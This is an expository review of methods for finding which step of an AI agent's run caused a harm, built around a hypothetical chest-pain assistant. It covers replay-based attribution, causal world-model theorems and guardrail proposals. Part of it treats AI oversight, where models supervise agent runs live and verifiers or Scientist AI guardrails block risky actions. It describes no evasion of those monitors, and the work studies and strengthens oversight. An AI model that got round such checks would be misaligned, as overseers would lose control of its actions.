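Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool's result, and y scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The agent chooses aₖ based on a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, its list of tools and all the messages so far. A developer can run the equations of this causal model because the language model produces aₖ and the tool produces oₖ.

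Five interventions are possible at a step:

- draw the action again from the same model in the same state
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step onward

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. Shah runs the agent forward many times after each intervention and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

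His method works by redrawing an action. Suppose the chest-pain assistant handles each message in three steps: it reads its stored notes on the user, grades the case as mild or severe, and writes the reply. Given a particular severe message, it wrongly grades the case as mild one time in five. It advises rest nine times in ten after grading a case mild, and one time in forty after grading it severe. Overall, it advises rest in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 20% of runs, which is the rate for severe cases in the developer's table. In the recorded run, it read the notes, graded the case mild and advised rest.

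| Step redrawn | Steps kept as recorded | Reruns that advise rest | Fall from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the notes | none | 20% | 80 points |
| Grading the case | notes | 20% | 80 points |
| Writing the reply | notes and grade | 90% | 10 points |

Reading the notes had no influence on the advice, yet redrawing that step appears to matter as much as redrawing the grade. The agent has to continue from the redrawn step, so it also redraws every later step, including the grade. Any step before the real mistake will therefore appear to matter as much as the mistake itself.

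Shah's solution is a point-of-commitment rule, which selects as the cause the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain, meaning that the confidence interval around the effect excludes zero. With ten reruns per step, the interval around the reply's ten-point effect would normally include zero, and the rule would correctly select the grade, but with a thousand reruns the interval would exclude zero, and the rule would select the reply. That answer is defensible, since the assistant could still have recovered at that point, but it's awkward that the result depends on how many reruns the investigator does.

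### Measuring where the chances fell

A graded measure avoids this problem. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

If success means telling the severe user to go to hospital, V is 0.8 at the start and after the notes, 0.1 after the wrong grade, and 0 after the reply. The losses at the three steps are 0, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to the initial 0.8, so the wrong grade accounts for seven-eighths of the loss. Redrawing step k in Shah's method estimates V(hₖ₋₁), so both methods can use the same reruns. One method finds the last point with some chance of success left, and the other finds the point where most of that chance was lost.

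Shen and colleagues used this measure to test what readers of transcripts had found. They gave two coding agents 150 real software problems and restarted 47 of one agent's failed runs from many different points, about 331 times each. They also asked four recent OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of these runs, and tested 95 of the marked steps directly. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 64 of those steps, fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by 20 or more at four. Seven of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Two of the four models also marked a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

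The measurements are quite noisy. Many probes used 16 restarts on each side of a step, so they could easily miss a real loss of ten points. The largest loss was measured with at least 32 restarts at both ends in only 13 of the 47 runs, which makes the figure of seven less certain than the general finding. A practical check, calculated from the recorded results, still supports that finding. Restarting the agent at the point chosen from the curves raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting where a judge had placed the mistake lowered it slightly.

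Redrawing can find only mistakes that the agent doesn't make every time. Suppose a note about panic attacks leads the assistant to advise rest every time. V is then zero from the start and never falls, so no step gets blamed. Shen and colleagues treat tasks with a success rate of one in eight or less as having nothing to locate. To find the cause of a consistent error, an investigator has to use one of Shah's other interventions, such as deleting the note.

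Intervening on the history can also reveal influences that a reader would not suspect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved wrong claims, with their wording unchanged, between a model's own reasoning and messages attributed to users, tools or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims shifted by 23 to 93 points.

### Two steps that fail only together

Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Suppose a reply is dangerous only if it both recommends rest and leaves out the signs that should send someone to hospital. If an investigator corrects either mistake, the danger disappears, so each seems fully responsible and the blame adds up to about twice what it should.

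Shah divides the blame with Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the probability of the bad outcome when the steps in S stay as recorded and the agent redraws all the others. An investigator adds the recorded steps one at a time and notes how much each raises this probability. The size of the rise depends on which steps are already in place, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For the first of two steps this gives

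φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In Shah's test model, each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, and the outcome is bad only if both do. The probability of a bad outcome is 1 with both steps kept as recorded, 0.3 with one kept, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither. Each step's exact share is therefore ½(0.3 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.3) = 0.455. The shares add up to 0.91, the difference in that probability between the recorded run and a fresh one. From simulated reruns, Shah estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step and a total of 0.909. Redrawing single steps gives 0.91 for the first step, because the second is redrawn with it, and 0.7 for the second, which together exceed the total difference.

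The computation required grows quickly, because the number of possible sets doubles with each step and passes a million at 20 steps. Shah therefore samples orders at random.

Shah validated both the Shapley estimates and the point-of-commitment rule only on synthetic models he built with a known cause. He is right that an attribution method needs such a check, and the results show that the arithmetic works. But they provide little evidence about real agents, whose runs an investigator must first restore correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah names a measure of how faithfully replay reproduces the agent's actions but reports no figure for it.

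### CausalFlow's yes-or-no score

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler score on about 3,000 problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing. For each step of a failed run, a language model that has seen feedback about the failure writes three corrected versions. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if any of them turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Among the successful corrections, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

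This score can easily attribute a failure to a step that didn't cause it. The chest-pain assistant gives good advice in 80% of fresh runs on the severe message. If the later steps are drawn again, almost any change to how it reads the notes will be followed by at least one success in three tries with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. A correction can also make up for a later step's mistake, for instance by adding "this looks like a heart attack" to the notes. That would rescue the run without showing that reading the notes had caused the failure. Bonagiri and colleagues report that most repaired runs had only one or two steps with a score of 1, so the problem may have been limited in their data.

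The size of the error depends on how often an agent recovers by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures by teams of web agents. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9% of them, while a single targeted change repaired 20.15%.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it reran the later steps only for programming problems, which account for 201 of those repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted how the run would have turned out. On the second view, these predictions hardly count as evidence, because they again rely on a judge's opinion instead of an experiment.

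### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a control to account for lucky recoveries. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action for it. The software restores the world to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

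A control is important because when Canale and Soulis replayed the agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction.

All the runs took place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The simulation is deterministic, and before each intervention the software checked that every earlier result was byte-for-byte identical. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered from when restarted. That left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. The benchmark therefore includes errors that an agent makes every time, which redrawing cannot locate, but mostly excludes one-off errors like the chest-pain assistant's wrong grade.

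The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success by 51.3 points over the placebo, with a confidence interval from 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

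In one run, the agent was supposed to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo. Two models had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, and it succeeded three times, compared with none under the placebo. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step before the email, and the agent failed every time, compared with three successes in five placebo runs. All three diagnoses are plausible to someone reading the transcript, and only the reruns showed that changing the refund made things worse.

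Guessing the last step did not work well when Canale and Soulis tested it. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when they forced it to intervene at the end of each run. They cite Naagarajan and Streif's figure of 67% to 96% as a finding about existing benchmarks in general, which is broader than what Naagarajan and Streif measured, but this does not affect the comparison within Canale and Soulis's own data.

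They also warn that an effective repair need not identify the original cause. An agent may skip a policy document at step 5 and issue the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund can both rescue the run, and either counts as a repair under the score. For the chest-pain assistant, replacing "rest" with "go to hospital" in the reply scores 100 points, since the placebo never succeeds. Correcting the grade scores 97.5 − 10 = 87.5 points. The reply therefore gets the highest score, even though most of the chance of good advice disappeared when the assistant graded the case.

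An overseer may care more about the repair than about where it came from, but even then, a model that explains failures well afterward may not supervise well. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch the same runs live, without knowing which would fail, and let them intervene at most once. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the better diagnosers, improved the failing runs by 30.6 points, 14.5 fewer than when it diagnosed them afterward. The other three models that took both roles showed no clear difference.

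### Random variation in the model

One objection is that many systems behave differently when re-run. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can give different replies to identical messages. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the total. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change that order. Sometimes the difference is enough to change a word, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Shah adds that some current models don't let users set the temperature.

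Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks at temperature zero. When they started from the beginning, the same failure returned only 68% of the time. They then recorded every exchange with the model and the tools and fed the recorded answers back to the agents up to a chosen point, checking that each request matched the original. With this method, the failure returned 81% of the time. Some reruns still did not reproduce it because everything after the chosen point ran live.

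Shah replies that an investigator should compare distributions of outcomes and not expect a single run to repeat itself. This works well for measuring how much a step changes the chances of a bad outcome. It works less well for a single past case, because a counterfactual has to keep the random numbers that picked the words, whereas each new run draws new ones. Reusing the old numbers would help in principle, but once one reply has changed, the later words are drawn from different options, and the same number no longer corresponds to the same choice. Shah leaves this problem open.

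### Restoring the rest of the world

An investigator has to restore the system's environment as well as the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions and no language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states they tried. But the copies differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

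An investigator who only compared the copies with each other would have missed the divergences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every study to report how often unedited replays agree with the original run. They found no such figure in the replay methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow. The divergences never changed the final result in their test, so it is unclear how much damage they do in practice.

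Restoration is also often impossible. Shen and colleagues ran their coding agents in sealed containers without network access, but could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly because some programs printed values that changed each time. *DoVer* (2025), an earlier method, tests explanations by editing an agent's plans or messages. It needs a system that can save and reload its state, and adding that ability took considerable engineering work.

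Re-running the system is harder still when its tools act on the real world. Nobody can replay a bank transfer or an ambulance call, and Shah excludes such tools and uses imitations. An investigator can feed recorded results back to the agent up to the step in question, but after the change the agent may make a request that it never made in the original run. Somebody then has to simulate the answer, and the conclusion depends on how accurate that simulation is. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, likewise observe that the text of a run is not enough to reconstruct hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed.

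### Using the same model

Rerunning a failure with a cheaper or more capable model than the one that failed can lead investigators to the wrong repair. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compares ways of choosing which step to repair when a small agent fails at simulated household tasks. The small agent's chance of success was 25 points lower when reruns by a larger model from the same family guided the choice than when its own reruns did. The larger model could often recover from mistakes that defeated the small one, so its reruns did not show which repairs the small one needed.

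A newer version of the same model did even worse. After Liao and Liang trained the agent further on verified repairs, the repairs chosen by rerunning the trained version lowered its predecessor's score by 55 to 60 points. A developer who updates the chest-pain assistant and deletes the old version may therefore be unable to investigate what the old version did. Outside investigators who have access only to the current version face the same problem.

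### How much of the harm replay can explain

Replay is the best evidence available of the assistant's own part in the case. A developer with the saved model can send it the user's exact message a thousand times and find that it advises rest in about 200 runs. That share is the probability needed to weight the logs. With further reruns, the developer can trace the advice to the wrong grade.

The claim that only re-running the system can show a cause is still too strong, because ordinary use sometimes produces a natural experiment, as in Kireyev's study of refusals. When the logs cover enough people who got different replies to the same prompt, re-running the system adds little.

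Replay also ends with the system's reply. The simulated shop could check whether a refund was correct, but the family is asking about a user who read the advice, decided to stay at home and had a heart attack, and nobody can re-run that user's evening with different advice. The developer still has to use other users' records to estimate how the advice affects the risk of harm.

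## The third view: the system's own causal model can do the work

Investigators can identify an effect from logs only if someone supplies a causal graph, and replaying the system doesn't show what the user does after receiving the reply. On the third view, a capable AI system can solve both problems because it must already have learned how the relevant parts of the world affect one another. An investigator could extract that knowledge instead of drawing a graph, and the system could use it to predict the effects of its outputs.

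The argument is that advice based only on correlations can fail when circumstances change. A system that had learned only the raw correlation in the chest-pain logs would tell everyone to rest. One that had learned a richer set of correlations might give good advice for years, then fail when a new drug made heart attacks rarer or the nearest hospital closed. Advice that stayed good through every such change would have to reflect which facts depend on which, because those dependencies determine which old patterns still hold.

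Two theorems from Google DeepMind count against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it without any internal representation. But both theorems depend on conditions that matter a great deal for attribution.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The paper measures performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible one. The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices and makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

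The assistant's grading step shows how. Suppose a correct grade of "mild" or "severe" scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. An investigator asks for a grade but tells the grader only which population the user comes from, not what the user wrote. Among ordinary users, 20% of cases are severe, so the best grade is "mild". The best grade changes to "severe" for a second population in which every case is severe.

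The investigator now mixes the two, drawing a share q of users from the ordinary population and the rest from the other. The share of severe cases in the mixture is 0.2q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.8q. A good grader answers "severe" as long as this is above one half, and switches to "mild" when q reaches 0.625. An investigator who doesn't know the 20% figure can call it p, find the switch by trying many values of q, and solve

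0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5,

which gives p = 0.2. The grader's answers have revealed how common severe illness is, and the investigator has not looked at a single patient.

In general, let Δ₀ be the advantage of "severe" over "mild" in the second population, and Δ₁ its advantage in the ordinary one. The switch comes at

q = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀).

Here Δ₀ is 1 and Δ₁ is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which again gives 0.625. The investigator knows Δ₀ from the scoring rule, so they can infer Δ₁ from the switch and then the probability from Δ₁.

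The same method finds causal arrows. Suppose some users take a preventive drug. If the investigator changes the ordinary population so that everyone takes it, the grader switches at q = 0.556, which means 10% of cases would be severe. If nobody takes it, the grader switches at 0.667, which means 25% would be severe. The drug therefore affects severity. A third of users must be taking it for the two rates to average to the 20% found earlier. The full proof repeats this for each variable, starting with those that directly affect the score and working back to their causes.

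Real agents make mistakes, so the grader may not switch at exactly the optimal q. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the investigator's estimate of p will lie between 16% and 24%. If the regret can be as high as 0.1, the estimate could be from 0% to 18% with the drug and from 17% to 32% without it. These ranges overlap, so the investigator can no longer be sure that the drug makes a difference. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows but contains no false ones.

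### What the first theorem assumes

The result holds under these conditions:

- The decision is unmediated, meaning that nothing the decision influences goes on to influence the score. In symbols, Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅, where Desc_D contains the variables downstream of the decision D, and Anc_U contains those upstream of the score, or utility, U.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed.
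- The agent's regret stays within the bound under every mixture of local interventions on those variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that uses only its own value, such as fixing it or flipping it. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the set of variables includes every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all.
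- The investigator knows the utility function.

Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average. The theorem also assumes the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that has to work out the change for itself needs at least the same knowledge.

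For an AI system judging its own outputs, the first condition is the main obstacle. Grading meets it because a grade by itself does not alter the illness, but advice does not, since it changes what the user does and therefore whether the user comes to harm. Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where the patients have received some treatment. To sort them well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. This is a lot of causal knowledge, but none of it concerns the effects of the doctor's own decisions.

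Leaving the user's behaviour out of the model, so that harm depends directly on severity and advice, would make the task formally unmediated but wouldn't solve the problem. The harm rates in the developer's table would become the utility function, which the investigator has to know in advance. The method would then need the effect of the advice as an input, and that effect is what we want to find out. With these rates, "go" is also the better advice in both groups, so a good agent would never switch and we would learn nothing from its choices.

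Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to decisions that act on the environment, because the restriction mostly serves to simplify the proof. They may well be right, but they do not prove it.

The theorem also doesn't show that any existing system is robust enough for it to apply. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot become robust. Hidden confounders are therefore as much of an obstacle for a system in training as for an analyst working from logs. A language model has one advantage over that analyst, because its training text includes reports of clinical trials and explanations of how diseases work. Experiments are needed to find out how much causal knowledge current models have gained from such text.

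### Recovering the effects of an agent's own actions

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) studies agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment is always in some state s, and an action a moves it to a new state s′ with probability P_ss′(a). In the chest-pain example, s is "severely ill at home", a is the advice "rest", s′ is "harmed", and the probability is 50%. The paper calls an approximation of all these probabilities a world model. Such a model describes the effects of the agent's own actions, which the 2024 theorem leaves out.

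The agent in this theorem receives goals, each made up of sub-goals that it must reach in order. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

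The proof again uses the agent's choice between two alternatives. Suppose the agent will take the same action from the same state 50 times. At the start, it must commit either to getting the outcome s′ at most k times or to getting it more than k times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If its choice flips when k is near 25, the probability of s′ is about one half. More repetitions give finer estimates, just as more tosses give a better estimate of a coin's bias.

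For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 51, the bound locates the 50% rate of harm after "rest" in severe cases to within 10.5 percentage points, and the 20% rate after "go" to within 8.4, which is enough to show that "rest" is worse. In mild cases the bounds are 3.0 points around a rate of 2% and 2.1 points around a rate of 1%, too wide to show which advice is safer. Narrowing the 3.0-point bound to half a point would take goals with more than 1,700 sub-goals. When the failure rate δ is very low and the goal depth n is large, the error shrinks faster than this bound suggests, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. But Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned about improbable transitions, and for an assistant with millions of users, most serious harms will be improbable.

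The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state, and every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. Medical advice violates at least two of these assumptions. No action returns a dead patient to being ill at home, so the agent could not make its 50 attempts. The assistant also sees a message, not the severity of the illness, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't observe.

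Observing the whole state also removes confounding, so the theorem's guarantee applies in the cases that an analyst with complete logs would already find easiest.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. This is a problem for applying the third view to chat assistants. An assistant that learned to write replies that a rater likes on first reading is closer to this case than to an agent pursuing a goal with 50 sub-goals, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to have learned what happens to users after they close the app. The third view is much more plausible for agents that carry out long tasks.

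In an experiment, the method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The environment had 20 states and five actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's bound was useless. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Low average regret may therefore be enough in practice. But the agents had learned from records of random actions, and no developer could collect such records for chest pain.

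A world model of this kind contains less causal structure than the graph in the 2024 result. If a user's pain and fear both rise overnight, the transition probabilities can predict both without showing which caused the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Both theorems let us recover answers about interventions, but not the equations needed to answer a counterfactual about one user. They also show only that an agent's choices contain this information, not that the agent uses it as a model or can report it. Proponents of the fourth view emphasize that gap.

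### Why a system must not treat its own outputs as evidence

A system with an accurate model of the world can still misjudge the effects of its outputs if it uses the model incorrectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not how the expert knew. In these records, every opened box contains a prize.

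Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice the way it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model then predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The location of the prize is a confounder, because it determined both the expert's choice and what the expert found. The model's own choice did not depend on the location, so the right calculation uses do(A = 1) and leaves the location as uncertain as before:

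P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The same thing can happen with chest pain. Suppose that doctors gave the advice in the developer's table after examining the patients, and that a model learned from transcripts that omit what the doctors found. When a user's message gives no clue to the severity, the chance that the case is severe is 20%. If the model advises rest and then treats that advice as if it came from a doctor, its estimate of that chance falls to 400 in 7,600, or 5.3%, and its predicted risk of harm is 4.5%. The correct figures are still 20% and 11.6%. If the user writes back in the morning, the model's earlier reply is in the transcript, and the model still wrongly treats it as a sign that the illness is mild.

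A system should therefore treat its own outputs as interventions and whatever comes from outside as evidence. Ortega and colleagues stress that this requires knowing the causal structure, because if choosing a box somehow caused the prize to appear in it, the system would be right to be certain that the prize was there.

A simulated gambling task with five options shows the mistake's effect over time. One option pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The model imitates an expert who picks the best option 60% of the time. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In one run it chose the same bad option in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more of the options and was mostly choosing the best one by the end. There were only three runs of each kind, so they illustrate the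 effect more than they measure it.

Training can teach the distinction. The system learns to predict observations from what actually happens. For actions, it makes its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. The less probability the system gave to the expert's action, the larger the training penalty. This needs an expert who can respond to the system's choices as it makes them. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because once the system departs from what the expert did, the record doesn't show what would have followed. Another record that begins with the same choice the system made may come from a patient with a different illness. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from records alone.

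The mistake matters little when the observations reveal the hidden facts. If a message clearly shows that the user is having a heart attack, the system's own earlier advice to "rest" barely affects what it concludes. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, avoids the mistake because it does not treat the actions themselves as evidence. Developers train most current assistants partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement, so we can't tell from theory alone how prone they are to self-delusion.

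### Proposals that use a world model to judge harm

Several researchers want to use a causal model to check an AI system's outputs before they take effect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of a given output. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

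A verifier needs a world model to check for harm. Without one, it can check that the assistant never writes certain sentences, but not what happens to the people who read them. Dalrymple and colleagues use almost the same example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They say a robust version of this rule would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on all sorts of facts. It would also need formal definitions of harm and causation. They cite existing proposals for these, but admit that neither concept is easy to formalise. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to extract its beliefs reliably.

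"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they already trust. Level 3 requires experts to audit the causal models fully. The knowledge implicit in a chat assistant would be at Level 1 at best, but a causal graph that an investigator extracted from the assistant and doctors then audited could reach Level 3.

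Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each of 50 steps, a guarantee that holds in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.99⁵⁰, about 60%. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The 2025 theorem supports this, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents for this kind of safety check. The argument is weaker for ordinary harms, because an assistant can give one user dangerous advice without being able to plan anything.

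Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe for each. This avoids predicting anyone's choices, but it works poorly for advice. If the range includes a user who stays at home whatever the assistant writes, the worst case for a severely ill user is the same after "go" as after "rest", so the check can't distinguish good advice from bad. *AI and World Models* (2026), a commentary on such proposals, likewise argues that a model with the power to veto harmful outputs would have to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one.

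*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a separate system, called Scientist AI, that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities under those theories. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to various harms, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set.

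A Scientist AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues include this approach to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. The approach suits a system that judges another system's outputs. But such predictions leave out the effects of the Scientist AI's own answers, so they couldn't show whether one of those answers had caused a harm.

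*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a formula for the check. Let τ be a theory of how the world works, s the current situation, a the proposed action, s′ the situation that follows and r a reward. The probability of harm, H = 1, is

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ_{s′,r} P_τ(s′, r | s, a) P_harm(H = 1 | s′).

The first factor predicts what the action leads to, much as the 2025 world model does, and the second gives the chance that the result counts as harmful. The formula works with any yes-or-no definition of harm. Since nobody knows the true theory, the method is meant to give cautious bounds on the probability.

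Suppose the developer of the chest-pain assistant adds a check that blocks any reply with more than a 10% risk of harm. If the severity is unknown, the check blocks "rest" (11.6%) and allows "go" (4.8%), as the developer wants. If the user is known to be severely ill, the risks are 50% and 20%, and the check blocks both replies. The user then gets no advice, although "go" would have cut the risk by more than half. The formula doesn't compare the reply with an alternative, so it also counts harm that would happen whatever the assistant wrote.

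A guardrail's predictions could also help after a harm if the developer kept them. If the record from that night put the risk at 50% for "rest" and 20% for "go", the family would have an estimate that nobody had adjusted to fit the outcome. The record would also show that the developer's own software had rated the advice as dangerous before the user read it.

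## The fourth view: a system's own model cannot be the evidence

On the fourth view, nothing that a system predicts or reports about its own outputs counts as evidence of what they caused. This includes predictions that the developer stored before the harm. They can't have been adjusted to fit the outcome, but they still come from the software whose advice is in dispute. The evidence has to come from sources outside the system, such as medical records, other users' outcomes, or experiments that outsiders can repeat.

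Four arguments support this view. Two are mathematical and concern what a learner or an observer can know. The other two concern a judge who made the mistake in question or who stands to gain from the verdict.

### What the training data leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what any system can learn from its data. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), given a causal model that answers questions about association, one can always find a second model that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers about interventions.

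Suppose a system learns from the developer's 10,000 chest-pain conversations but sees only the advice and the outcome, with nothing about severity. Harm followed "rest" in 4.5% of cases and "go" in 13.7%. At least three causal models produce exactly these records:

| Causal model | Harm if everyone is told "rest" | Harm if everyone is told "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Severity affects both advice and harm, and advice affects harm | 11.6% | 4.8% |
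| A hidden illness decides who comes to harm and makes "go" more likely, and advice has no effect | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Advice and harm have no common cause | 4.5% | 13.7% |

So "rest" may be dangerous, irrelevant or protective, and we cannot tell which from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues note that if a system can express only questions at one level, no amount of computing or data will let it answer questions at a higher level. They connect this result to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's adage "no causes-in, no causes-out".

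The theorem has exceptions, as its words "almost all" suggest. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), answers about interventions never follow from associations without further assumptions, but counterfactual answers do follow from interventions in some special cases. One is a fully deterministic model, in which the unobserved factors do not vary. The chest-pain example does not fit this case, because half of the severely ill users who got the advice "rest" came to harm and half did not, and in a deterministic model they would all have had the same outcome. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a version of the problem for individual cases, using models that give the same account of a case's history but predict different results from an intervention. It measures how far an investigator must go beyond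 the observed history to determine which prediction is right.

Another exception is a language model's own text. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that all three levels are equivalent for such text, as long as one conditions only on the starting variable, in effect the prompt. The replies a model might have given to a different prompt then have the same distribution as the replies it does give to that prompt. A developer can therefore find out how the assistant might have answered a reworded message by sending it that message. This test doesn't show how a different answer would have affected the user's heart.

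Pearl gave the best reply to this use of the theorem. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview, he explains that ChatGPT made him reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions. He had not allowed for text, which can contain causal knowledge that people have already worked out. He asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers both shoot when they get the same signal. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would have to start afresh on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He was speaking of the models of 2023.

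Systems can also learn by acting. Pearl places reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can compare the moves it has tried, but without a causal model it cannot infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or about two interventions combined. A commenter in the forum discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that systems can get causal knowledge from records of other agents' decisions, which show what those agents knew, what they did and what happened next.

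This reply works for general questions, such as whether hospital treatment saves heart attack patients. It is much weaker for the family's question, because no trial report describes the state of this user's arteries that night.

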